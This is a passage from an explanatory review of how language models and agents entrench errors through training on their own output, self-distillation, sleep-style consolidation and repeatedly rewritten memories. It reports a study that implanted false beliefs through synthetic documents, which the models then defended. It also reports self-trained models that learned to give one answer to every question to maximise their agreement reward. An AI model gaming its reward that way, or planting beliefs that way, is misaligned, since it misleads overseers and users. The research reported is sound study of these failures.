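The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is independent and equally large each round, and that every round adds the same number of examples. The input variables must be unrelated to one another, and each round must have at least two more examples than there are input variables. Most importantly, the proof assumes that nobody removes the original data.

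The formula also shows that accumulation never shrinks the first error, E₁, because every later batch copies it. In the long run, E₁ accounts for about 61% of the expected squared error. If the original data contained a consistent falsehood, accumulation would preserve it in full. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language-model experiment, so in these experiments the initial data anchors later models whether or not it is true.

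Accumulation keeps the error small but makes it slower to correct, because removing it takes more new data unless the program gives that data extra weight. After 100 rounds, a new batch of real data would make up only 1 part in 101 of the training set and would move the estimate about 1% of the way towards the truth. Under replacement, the same batch would remove nearly all the earlier error at once.

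### Why researchers disagree about the danger

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later proof by Dohmatob and colleagues of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the results on accumulation because the two groups use different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays below some limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the training set grows. An error that levels off at 1.64 meets the first standard but not the second.

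In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers use "collapse" for several things, and that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. Few developers would throw away all their real data after each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had earlier counted at least four meanings: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of artifacts from earlier models. Only the last is close to the strengthening of a false belief.

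The objection is a sound criticism of forecasts about large models trained on the web. It is less reassuring for systems that discard their original data by design, as Shin's does.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison that the earlier work lacked, between a program that reuses its own output to estimate an average and one that does not. If the program receives real data only once and then keeps adding its own output, its error rises towards the same limit of π²/6. If it ignores its own output and keeps using the original data, its error stays at 1. Offline passes therefore increase the error by up to 64%, even when the learner accumulates data.

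### How much fresh evidence is enough

Fresh evidence changes the result because it dilutes old errors as well as new ones. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analysed image generators that train each round on a share *a* of fresh data, with their own output making up the rest. An error from m rounds ago contributes to the current total in proportion to

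(1 − a)^(2m)

An error from ten rounds ago still counts for about 12% of its original contribution with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. The rule applies when each round adds only a small error. The total stays above zero because new errors keep being added. In one simulation with 10% fresh data, the output became more varied over 20 rounds, so a model can drift without losing variety.

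Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a program that accumulates data and cannot tell which examples are synthetic. When more than half of each new batch is real, the squared error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, so doubling the number of rounds halves it. When only 10% is real, the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve the squared error.

The problem is worse in classification, where the error can stop falling altogether. Suppose the previous model supplies 60% of the new labels and mislabels one kind of case, while the other 40% of labels are correct. Most new labels for that kind of case will repeat the mistake, so a program that chooses the rule agreeing with the most labels will keep it, however many labels arrive. Amin and colleagues prove that this standard method can stop improving once synthetic labels make up more than half of the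 new data, even in the simple problem of finding a cut-off point on a line.

This is the clearest theoretical case of a particular false belief resisting correction. The learner keeps receiving new evidence and even stores it, but its own repetitions outnumber that evidence.

The failure comes from the learning method as well as the data. Amin and colleagues also construct methods that eventually learn the correct rule even when synthetic labels far outnumber real ones, if computing time is unlimited. In their setting, a label that contradicts the previous model must be real, so a learner that remembers its earlier answers can use disagreements to identify real labels. Disagreement would be weaker evidence if real labels were sometimes wrong too.

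### Repeated accidents

If sampling error makes large models collapse so slowly, something else must explain why language models in some experiments start repeating themselves within ten rounds. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found one explanation in the software that generates the text.

A language model picks each word at random, giving more probable words a higher chance. The choice depends on a sequence of pseudo-random numbers, which researchers can reproduce exactly by reusing its starting number, called a seed. When researchers gave one seed to a whole batch in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, every text in the batch received the same numbers at the same positions. As a result, the model chose certain words in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts made the words more probable, and if the next round used the same seed, the same numbers favoured them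 again.

Liu and Han compared four ways of choosing seeds over three rounds of retraining. The table gives the share of four-word phrases that were unique, which was at least 98% before any retraining.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all texts, the same every round | 15% | 5% |
| One for all texts, changed every round | 96% | 98% |
| One per text, the same every round | 99.8% | 99.9% |
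| One per text, changed every round | 99.9% | 100% |

The rapid loss occurred only when many texts shared the same chance feature and it recurred in every round. Such a feature acts like a bias, whereas chance features that vary from text to text largely average out.

The repetition also continued after its cause was gone. One phrase had come to appear in every text from the smaller model. Liu and Han then generated new texts from the same trained model, using a separate seed for each, and the phrase still appeared in 46% of them. It had first appeared by chance in two texts, and none of the prompts contained it. Replay had turned a chance output into a lasting tendency, although repeating a phrase is not the same as holding a belief.

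They also found signs of shared seeds in the released data of one published study of collapse, where three quarters of the texts in one round occurred 54 to 60 times each. They did not establish how much this affected that study's conclusions. Shared seeds don't explain every failure. When they used separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three rounds even though their phrases remained varied. All eight models were small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and they ran most conditions only once.

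### Resetting the weights

In these experiments, each round began with a fresh copy of the original model, so the repeated phrases passed from round to round only through the text. Resetting the network had worked well for the robots with primacy bias, which then relearned from records of real events, but a reset cannot remove an error that is also in the training data.

Resets may still slow the decline in variety. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, retrained a language model on its own output for 50 rounds, either resetting to the original model each time or continuing from the latest one. They measured variety by converting the outputs to lists of numbers and calculating the logarithm of the volume they span. The measure fell by 151 with resets and by 1,537 without them. A second measure, designed to be conservative, did not detect the larger loss.

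Liu and Han made the same comparison in one model, with separate seeds, and found no difference over five rounds. The results may be compatible, because the sharpest decline in Gu's experiment began at about round 20.

### What collapse does to a false belief

Most of these experiments measure the variety of a model's output or the probability it assigns to real text, and neither measure shows whether the model has learned something false. A model can lose a rare truth without learning a falsehood in its place; for example, it may stop generating text about an obscure medieval architect. But if the rare truth corrects a popular mistake, losing it leaves the model with only the mistake.

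*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple model that chooses the next word after a given context and is retrained only on its own latest output. Eventually the model always chooses the same word after that context. The probability that it settles on a particular word equals that word's share at the start.

The same reasoning applies to answers as well as words. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each of 100 questions 80% of the time, and the same wrong answer the other 20%. After complete collapse, it should always answer about 80 questions correctly and always answer the other 20 or so wrongly, so its occasional mistakes on those 20 become permanent. A test that samples one answer per question would miss this change, because the average score would be about 80% before and after. A test that takes the most common of many answers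 would detect it, because the score would fall from 100% to about 80%.

In this model, collapse eliminates correct and incorrect minority answers at the same rate. But once the right answer has disappeared, the model cannot recover it from its own output, so any correction has to come from outside.

Real systems often favour probable answers more than this model does. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a language model choose likely words more often, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a low temperature made the error grow faster under replacement. Favouring probable answers should help whichever answer is already more common, right or wrong. A misconception that is more common than the right answer should therefore win more often than its original share would predict.

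There is little direct evidence about facts. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "knowledge collapse", in which models kept producing fluent, confident text long after their factual accuracy began to fall. That would make the problem hard to notice. However, a fall in accuracy could mean either that wrong answers are multiplying or that one wrong answer is taking over. In their own small test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from training on contaminated data, but their synthetic text came from a single round of generation, so the test doesn't show what happens over many rounds.

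An experiment could settle this by asking the same factual questions many times after each round and recording how often each wrong answer appears. If one wrong answer to each question becomes more common, the model is entrenching particular falsehoods. If the wrong answers keep changing, as in the church-tower example, the model is losing knowledge without entrenching any particular falsehood. Adding the same number of correct statements at different rounds would show whether the errors also become harder to remove.

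## Self-distillation and sleep phases in language models

In self-distillation, a language model trains on targets produced by a copy of itself. If the two copies were identical, the model would only be rehearsing its own output. In recent methods, the teacher copy gets extra material, such as a worked example, a correct solution or feedback on an earlier attempt, while the student copy gets only the question. Training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's, so the model learns to answer as though it had the extra material.

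Self-distillation is a form of consolidation, and supporters hope it will let models keep learning after release without catastrophic forgetting. But the teacher model can be wrong, either because its extra material is wrong or because it makes the same mistakes as the student.

### What repeated distillation keeps

The theory starts with a simpler case in which the teacher has no extra material. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett analysed this case in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) using kernel regression, which predicts the value of a new example from the values of similar ones. They fitted a model to labelled data, replaced the labels with the model's predictions, fitted a new model to those, and repeated the process.

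Kernel regression in effect splits the labels into patterns. Each pattern has a strength d, which is large if similar examples share the pattern and small if the pattern separates examples that look alike. A penalty λ discourages complicated fits. If λ is the same in every round, each fit multiplies a pattern by

d / (d + λ)

Keeping λ fixed is a simplification, since Mobahi and colleagues let it vary so that each model stays within a set distance of its targets. With λ = 0.1, this much of each pattern remains:

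| Strength of the pattern (d) | After 1 fit | After 5 fits | After 20 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1 | 91% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 3% | almost nothing |

Random labelling mistakes spread across all the patterns in the data, and the part that falls on weak patterns soon disappears, so a few rounds of self-distillation can make a model more accurate. But a coherent mistake, such as labelling every wolf photographed in snow as a dog, follows a strong pattern because those photographs resemble each other. It survives exactly as well as a true pattern of the same strength.

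Self-distillation can remove weak but true patterns along with the noise, which can create an error even when every label is correct. Suppose a model estimates whether a penguin can fly by adding two patterns. The general rule about birds contributes +1 and has d = 1, while the exception for penguins contributes −2 and has d = 0.1. In the labels, the total is −1, which means penguins cannot fly. After one fit, the total is 0.91 − 1.00 = −0.09, which still gives the correct answer. After two, it is 0.83 − 0.50 = +0.33, and the model wrongly predicts that penguins can fly.

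In this theory no pattern grows, because d/(d + λ) is always below 1, so an error can only become a larger share of what is left. The error also remains correctable, since each round fits a new model and fitting one to corrected labels would remove it. Neither conclusion carries over to language models, because they usually continue from their existing weights and train on text they have just generated.

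### Learning from a demonstration

The most encouraging results come from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), repeats four steps:

1. The student gets a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher gets the same question, an expert's answer to it, and an instruction to respond in its own way.
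3. At each point in the student's answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The basic quantity to reduce is the average, over answers y that the student writes, of

log [ π(y | x) / π(y | x, c) ]

where x is the question, c the demonstration and π the probability that the model gives to the answer. The average is zero when the demonstration makes no difference, which means the student has absorbed it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a closely related measure worked better in practice.

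Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the expert's answers and tends to damage its other abilities. SDFT requires a smaller change. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them with a demonstration. With the demonstration, its behaviour also moved about half as far from the original as a fine-tuned model's did (0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions).

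Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model got every detail right in 89% of its answers, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%.

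The articles in the experiment were presumably accurate, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations to future work. But the model had no earlier knowledge of these disasters to check the articles against. A wrong death toll would presumably have entered the weights just as efficiently, and the result on indirect questions suggests that the error would have spread to related answers.

The trained student made one small error, sometimes beginning answers with phrases like "Based on the text…" when only the teacher had been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training suppressed the error, though Shenfeld and colleagues call the fix a heuristic rather than a principled solution.

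### A teacher that changes with the student

As the student improves, the teacher has to change too or it falls behind. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher was stable but gave worse results. Using the latest student as the teacher made training diverge, because small random changes in the student passed to the teacher and came back amplified. Their compromise was a moving average. After each training step, the program sets

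new teacher weights = (1 − α) × old teacher weights + α × student weights

where α controls how fast the teacher follows. After 50 steps with α = 1%, the original model still makes up 61% of the teacher. With α = 5% it makes up only 8%, so almost everything the teacher now approves of comes from the recent student.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that this difference can be decisive. They tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees a correct solution, and compared it with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO generates several answers to each question and scores each answer as a whole:

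advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It gives every token in an answer the same credit, whereas SDPO gives each token its own target.

Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes out long reasoning before it answers. They trained it on four subjects in turn. The table gives its average score on ten tests, in percent.

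| Last subject trained | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.60 | 61.60 | 61.60 |
| Mathematics | 64.47 | 64.26 | 60.64 |
| Science | 66.89 | 66.97 | 55.31 |
| Tool use | 69.12 | 59.00 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 69.90 | 52.55 | 0.02 |

With the fast-moving teacher, the model ended up repeating "\boxed", the formatting command that marks a final answer in mathematics, endlessly. The mathematics and science questions had included an instruction to use this command, but the tool-use questions did not. Wang and colleagues think that the student produced the command out of habit, that the teacher gave it a high probability because the teacher was a recent version of the student, and that the next update then made the command more likely.

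The habit then persisted through training on coding. The teacher's prompt contained a "previously correct solution". If those solutions came from the model's own attempts, a model that got every attempt wrong would have no correct solutions to learn from.

Changes to the training helped only partly. With coding as the third subject, the model kept most of its ability in mathematics and science but scored under 1% on both tool-use tests. When the program ignored a random 75% of the tokens, the average score after the third subject was 23.51% instead of 0.05%.

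Following earlier work, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate for SDPO ten times higher than for GRPO, so larger steps may account for some of the extra forgetting compared with GRPO. This does not affect the comparison between the two teachers, because both used the higher rate.

SDPO can lower performance even with a frozen teacher. In a related model that answers without long reasoning, this setup reduced the average score from 51.61% to 34.85% after training on mathematics alone, and to 11.63% after three subjects. GRPO raised the average to 71.84%.

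Wang and colleagues also tried a teacher that stays frozen for ten steps, then moves towards the student in one jump. To match a moving average with α = 5%, each jump has to cover about 40% of the distance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The figures below are averages over five tests after training on mathematics only.

| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 67.43 |
| Moves 5% after every step | 65.34 |
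| Moves 40% every ten steps | 71.84 |
| Frozen throughout | 71.88 |
| Replaced by the current student every ten steps | 72.94 |

The two teachers that moved at the same overall speed differed by 6.5 points. The constant movement did the damage, because it let each small fluctuation in the student influence the next update. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps was slightly better than never changing it, so a recent teacher is useful if it stays fixed for a while.

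This partly explains why Shenfeld and colleagues favoured a moving average. In Wang's experiments on mathematics, an average with α = 1% also did slightly better than a frozen teacher on a wider set of tests. However, the best rate depended on the subject, and the frozen teacher did best on tool use.

### Copying more than the answer

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why self-distillation changes a model more than necessary. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using method A in 20% of its answers, B in another 20% and C in 10%. To raise its success rate to 80% with the least change, training should scale up all three methods by the same factor, to 32%, 32% and 16%. A teacher that has seen a solution by method A might instead use A in 80% of its answers and never use B or C.

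Both models succeed equally often, but the teacher's change moves the model further from the original. Measured by the same kind of logarithm as before, the distance is 0.93 for the teacher's change and 0.19 for the even-handed one. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's change can never be the smaller of the two. Their theorem doesn't show that the extra distance does any harm, so they assume, based on earlier experiments, that a model forgets more the further it moves.

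The extra distance can introduce errors, because the teacher's preference may include anything peculiar to the solution it was given. The risk is greater when the student also copies the teacher's reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that long reasoning often contains incorrect intermediate claims even when the final answer is right. Copying the reasoning as well as the answer lowered the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 56% to 38% with a frozen teacher and from 34% to 8% with the fast-moving teacher. Copying the reasoning helped on tool use, where it is short and follows a fixed format.

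Wang and colleagues had some success with a simple remedy, averaging the trained weights with the original ones. After mathematics training, an equal mixture raised the score on a difficult science test from 58.7% to 62.3%, compared with 62.9% before training, and kept most of the gain on AIME. This requires a saved copy of the original weights.

### Losing the habit of checking

A teacher model that can see the solution has little need to stop and reconsider. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length, using a teacher that was shown a full solution to each mathematics problem. All five got worse on three competition tests. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while the least affected model lost less than one percentage point.

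To find the cause, the researchers trained the smallest model with a larger model as its teacher. The small model's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. The harm therefore came from the information that only the teacher had, not from learning from a teacher.

The effect shows up in words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which often mark where a model reconsiders. A teacher without the solution tended to encourage these words in the student's reasoning, while a teacher with the solution discouraged them. Afterwards the students checked, backtracked and hedged less, even after accounting for their shorter answers. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution.

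This bears indirectly on resistance to correction. A reasoning model often catches its own mistakes partway through an answer, and a student that has learned the teacher's confidence without the teacher's information will catch fewer. Kaur and colleagues measured accuracy and wording but did not follow particular mistakes, so their results don't show whether any one false belief became more persistent.

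Kaur and colleagues' results appear to conflict with Wang's, in which a frozen teacher raised the same model's AIME score from 33% to 56%. Different limits on answer length probably explain the conflict. Kaur and colleagues allowed 38,912 tokens, and the untrained model scored 80%. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 14,336 tokens in training, and probably in testing too, since the untrained model scored only 33%. Kaur's self-distilled models also matched or beat the originals when answers had to be short. Some of Wang's improvement may therefore come from reaching an answer before the limit rather than from better mathematics.

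### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues at Google developed a sleep framework that builds self-distillation into a regular cycle. Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents it as a way for models to keep integrating new facts while forgetting less. The network's memory blocks form a chain from fast-changing to slower, and each block passes its contents to the next, slower one before new learning overwrites them.

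In the first stage, called knowledge seeding, the program computes the fast block's next update without yet applying it. The teacher is the current model, and the student is the same model with the update applied and a small set of new parameters added to the slower block. Training changes only the new parameters and continues until the student behaves like the teacher despite the update.

The program also trains the student to imitate the teacher. It gives the student the beginning of a text the teacher wrote, and the student generates a continuation. The reward is higher if the continuation means the same as the teacher's and uses similar wording. Afterwards the program clears the temporary parameters that earlier sleep phases added to the fast block.

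Every part of this stage rewards matching the earlier model. If the teacher has learned a false statement, a student that repeats it scores better than one that corrects it. Freezing the older parameters prevents new learning from damaging old knowledge, and it should protect old mistakes equally well.

The second stage, dreaming, does test whether the generated text helps the model. The model reads some material and writes synthetic training texts, called dreams, about it. To encourage new combinations, the program also routes each dream through a randomly chosen part of the network that may be unrelated to the subject. It keeps the dreams likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A dream gets a reward of 1 if its copy then does better on a chosen task, and 0 otherwise. The model learns to write more dreams like the rewarded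 ones.

The reward therefore depends on usefulness, and a dream can be useful without being entirely true. For example, a dream about a bridge might give the right opening date but the wrong architect. If the test covers only the date, the dream is rewarded, and the model learns the wrong architect along with the right date. A task with reliable answers provides some new evidence, but only about what it covers.

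Dreaming helped in the tests. After training on a single passage, the model correctly answered 48.9% of questions about it without seeing it again, compared with 35.7% when Behrouz and colleagues left out the dreams. With 200 passages, the figures were 46.2% and 36.2%. SEAL, the earlier method that dreaming builds on, scored 46.7% with one passage and 43.2% with 200.

More than half of the answers were still wrong, and Behrouz and colleagues did not record whether those mistakes came from the dreams or persisted from one sleep phase to the next. They also did not plant false information to see how sleep would affect it. They acknowledge that repeated self-improvement can cause forgetting or collapse, and they designed the first stage to reduce that risk. Their tests support the claim about forgetting but do not show whether sleep entrenches errors.

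### When agreement counts as being right

Some methods use neither demonstrations nor answer keys. The model answers a question many times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. This can work because a model's wrong answers often differ from one another, while its correct answers agree. But when the most common answer is wrong, the program rewards the model for its mistake.

GRPO can entrench an error when answers are rewarded for matching the majority. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer 12 times and the right answer 4 times. Each wrong answer earns a reward of 1 and each right answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58 and each right answer −1.73. After training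 on these advantages, the model should give the wrong answer even more often.

A rising average score can hide entrenched errors. For example, a model might be tested on 100 questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 70% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Its average score is 58%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, the average rises to 70%, but its chance of being right on those 30 questions falls from 30% to zero.

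Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested training of this kind in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first, their models improved about as much on mathematics as models trained on the correct answers, but with longer training their performance collapsed. The models had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement. Stopping early helped, as did taking the majority answers from an earlier, fixed version of the model. The second remedy resembles Wang's frozen teacher, since in both cases the standard comes from a fixed model rather than the latest student.

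Voting among a model's answers is safer when the model can consult a source. Behrouz and colleagues describe GATES, a 2026 method in which the teacher answers several times with access to a document, and its influence on the student depends on how well those answers agree. This should filter out occasional misreadings, but not mistakes in the document itself, because every careful reading would repeat them.

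### How firmly trained-in falsehoods hold

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues gave language models false facts in several ways. They then tested whether the models used those facts in related reasoning, and whether the models kept to them when asked to scrutinize their answers or when challenged directly. The study covered ordinary training rather than self-distillation. None of the experiments described above planted a known falsehood and then tried to argue the model out of it.

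Training a model on many synthetic documents that treated a falsehood as true often produced a belief that held up well, whereas stating the falsehood in the prompt or directly editing a few of the model's weights did not. The trained models applied the false fact in new contexts and defended it much as they defended real knowledge. Measurements of their internal activity often failed to distinguish the implanted facts from true ones.

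Training on many varied texts that a language model has generated from one claim moves the claim into the weights, which is uncomfortably close to consolidation. Dreaming does this with a passage, and SDFT's test on natural disasters used generated questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. Variety helps a model learn true facts thoroughly, and it probably helps the model learn false claims too.

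Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were much more fragile, and their internal traces differed from those of real knowledge. This fits the experiments in which rats quickly consolidated new information that matched what they already knew. Plausible errors are therefore the most likely to last, and they are also the hardest for a person reviewing the training data to notice.

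These challenges took place in conversation, which doesn't change the model's weights. A model that keeps asserting a false fact despite counterarguments might still stop after a little training on corrected documents. A full test of resistance would measure how many corrected documents are needed, both for models that had consolidated the falsehood and for models that had been exposed to it only once.

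## Agent memories that a language model keeps rewriting

An agent with a text memory can learn without changing its weights. An error in its notes should be easier to find and fix than one spread across billions of weights. But the same language model usually writes, revises and acts on the notes, and each revision starts from the previous version.

### Copying past solutions

The simplest text memory stores each task with the agent's solution. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the stored solution as an example to follow. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this design with three agents, one that wrote code to query hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This is useful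 when the stored solution is correct, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake, and storing the result adds a second bad example to the memory.

| What the agent adds to its starting examples | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
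| Solutions that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every solution did worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. To measure the effect of copied mistakes, Xiong and colleagues ran a second driving agent that retrieved the same examples but with the correct solutions. When the first agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, it kept falling further behind the second. When it stored only solutions that matched the known answer, it eventually caught up.

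Deleting records that had led to poor results usually helped when the results were judged against known answers. When a language model judged them instead, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Raw records can therefore entrench errors too, if the agent has no reliable way to tell good records from bad ones.

### Lessons written from correct solutions

Many newer systems turn their records into lessons and keep revising those lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the most obvious source of error by giving the model correct solutions to learn from.

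They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A generator made each puzzle by combining one of six ways to select objects, such as the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or shifting them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved the puzzles by writing short programs, and also wrote the lessons.

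The main experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. After writing lessons from all 19 correct solutions at once, the model still solved 18 of the puzzles using those lessons. When it instead updated its lessons after every puzzle and went through the set repeatedly, it solved only 10 (52.6%) by the tenth round. The abstract's failure rate of 54% seems to be a mistake, since 9 failures out of 19 is 47%.

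Over ten repeat runs, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with piecemeal ones. Consolidating in one pass did less harm, but accuracy still fell from 100%. Some of that fall may be a selection effect, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle only some of the time is unlikely to repeat a perfect score. The comparison between the two schedules doesn't have this problem, and the gap of 14 points is about four standard errors.

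Zhang and colleagues also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Over ten runs, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the puzzles in every run. The drop from the first round to the tenth is strong evidence that repeated rewriting does harm, because the model was going back over the same correct solutions.

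The solver also often followed bad lessons from the damaged memory, even though the same prompt included ten worked examples of the puzzle's rule that it could have used to reject them. An automated search for better instructions raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The instructions it found told the model to study the examples first and treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint. Much of the harm therefore came from the model trusting the lessons too much.

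### How good evidence turns into bad lessons

One cause is misgrouping, in which the model writes a single lesson from puzzles that don't belong together. In one case, it started from puzzles about objects inside a frame. Its lesson was to look outside the frame for an object of the same shape, then mark the centre of the inside object with the outside object's colour. The model had combined parts of three puzzle families into a rule that fit none of the six.

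GPT-5.4 can tell the families apart if it has enough time. When it was allowed to keep raw records, it built a store covering all six families, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged families that it might later have separated.

Written lessons worked better when they were drawn from each type of task separately than when they were drawn from a mixed pool. In McClelland's penguin simulation, by contrast, mixing old and new material protected the network.

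Another cause is that lessons lose their preconditions. After ten rounds on a set of 19 puzzles from all six families, GPT-5.4's memory contained just one lesson: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. This works for some puzzles, but the lesson no longer included any condition for when to use it. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model a new puzzle in which the rule was to erase every object of one colour. With the lesson, the model wrote a program that looked for a frame and produced an empty grid, and it got all ten test grids wrong. Without the lesson, it wrote an eight-line program that got all ten right.

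Conditions can also disappear gradually. An early version of another frame lesson recorded that the objects inside are sometimes mirrored and included instructions for mirroring them. A later version replaced this with a mention of recolouring, and the final version replaced that with a mention of shifting. Each rewrite kept the general procedure but lost an exception that an earlier version had recorded correctly.

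Overfitting is the third cause. When the model repeatedly consolidated puzzles from a single family, its memory worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Repetition can also make a lesson too vague. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times from one task, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned size. The last only advised finding the maximum of a "derived per-object numeric attribute", so the solver has to guess which attribute matters.

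Most of these lessons were true rules applied too widely or too narrowly. GPT-5.4 formed a more clearly false belief when it also saw its failed attempts. Several failed programs contained a line that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model turned this bug into a rule about "glyph-like objects" whose strokes had to be shifted, though no puzzle contained such objects. By the end of the run, two of the five lessons in memory were versions of this invented rule.

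### What the agent loses by rewriting

To find out which part of an update causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of solved puzzles under different restrictions, then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the new puzzles.

| How the agent keeps its memory | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its lessons in place | 43.2% |
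| Adds lessons and can see the old ones, but never edits or deletes | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The agent in the last row is the comparison, because it had the same experience but never consolidated it. The rewritten lessons were slightly better than no memory, but they had lost most of the value of the original records.

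Zhang and colleagues call rewriting lessons in place the most damaging single step. The cleanest test compares the first and third rows, which differ only in whether the model may edit old lessons, and shows a 21-point gap. But hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones made almost as much difference, 20 points. Old lessons seem to do harm both when the model edits them and when they influence what it writes next.

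The remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% may arise because the raw records in the table contain solutions as code. Records written in ordinary language scored 70.4%, about the same as lessons the model wrote without seeing earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the gap as information lost when the model first writes a lesson.

These comparisons are rough because the paper gives no run-to-run variation for the three middle rows, and the first row's score had a standard deviation of almost 7 points. Hiding the old lessons stopped helping when the model consolidated eight puzzles at a time, possibly because it then made only 50 updates and had fewer chances to build on its own mistakes. With the old lessons hidden, the model also wrote so many duplicates that they eventually overflowed its context window. Larger batches generally helped, and ordinary rewriting scored 59.0% with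 32 puzzles per update.

Agents that could choose to keep, delete or consolidate their records mostly kept them. The raw records provided nearly all of the benefit of having a memory, and agents with only the consolidated lessons did no better than agents with an empty memory.

Agents also did well on other tasks with separate records of each episode. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with the records, and between 57% and 75% with three systems that write lessons. But lessons sometimes worked better. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with its best lesson-writing system and at most 70% with records.

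*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on questions that require reasoning over several events in a changing history, such as whether a condition still holds. All four did worse than a simple keyword search over the history. The model scored 96% when given the relevant events, so it was capable of the reasoning.

These results support Colaco and Lahjouji's prediction that errors don't increase if an agent can go back to the originals, at least when the originals are correct. But raw records grow without limit, and an agent can read only so much before each task. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to write lessons, and recommend writing them less often and keeping the records they came from.

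### Do more capable agents avoid the problem?

Zhang and colleagues also gave four models full control over their own memories through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise or delete anything.

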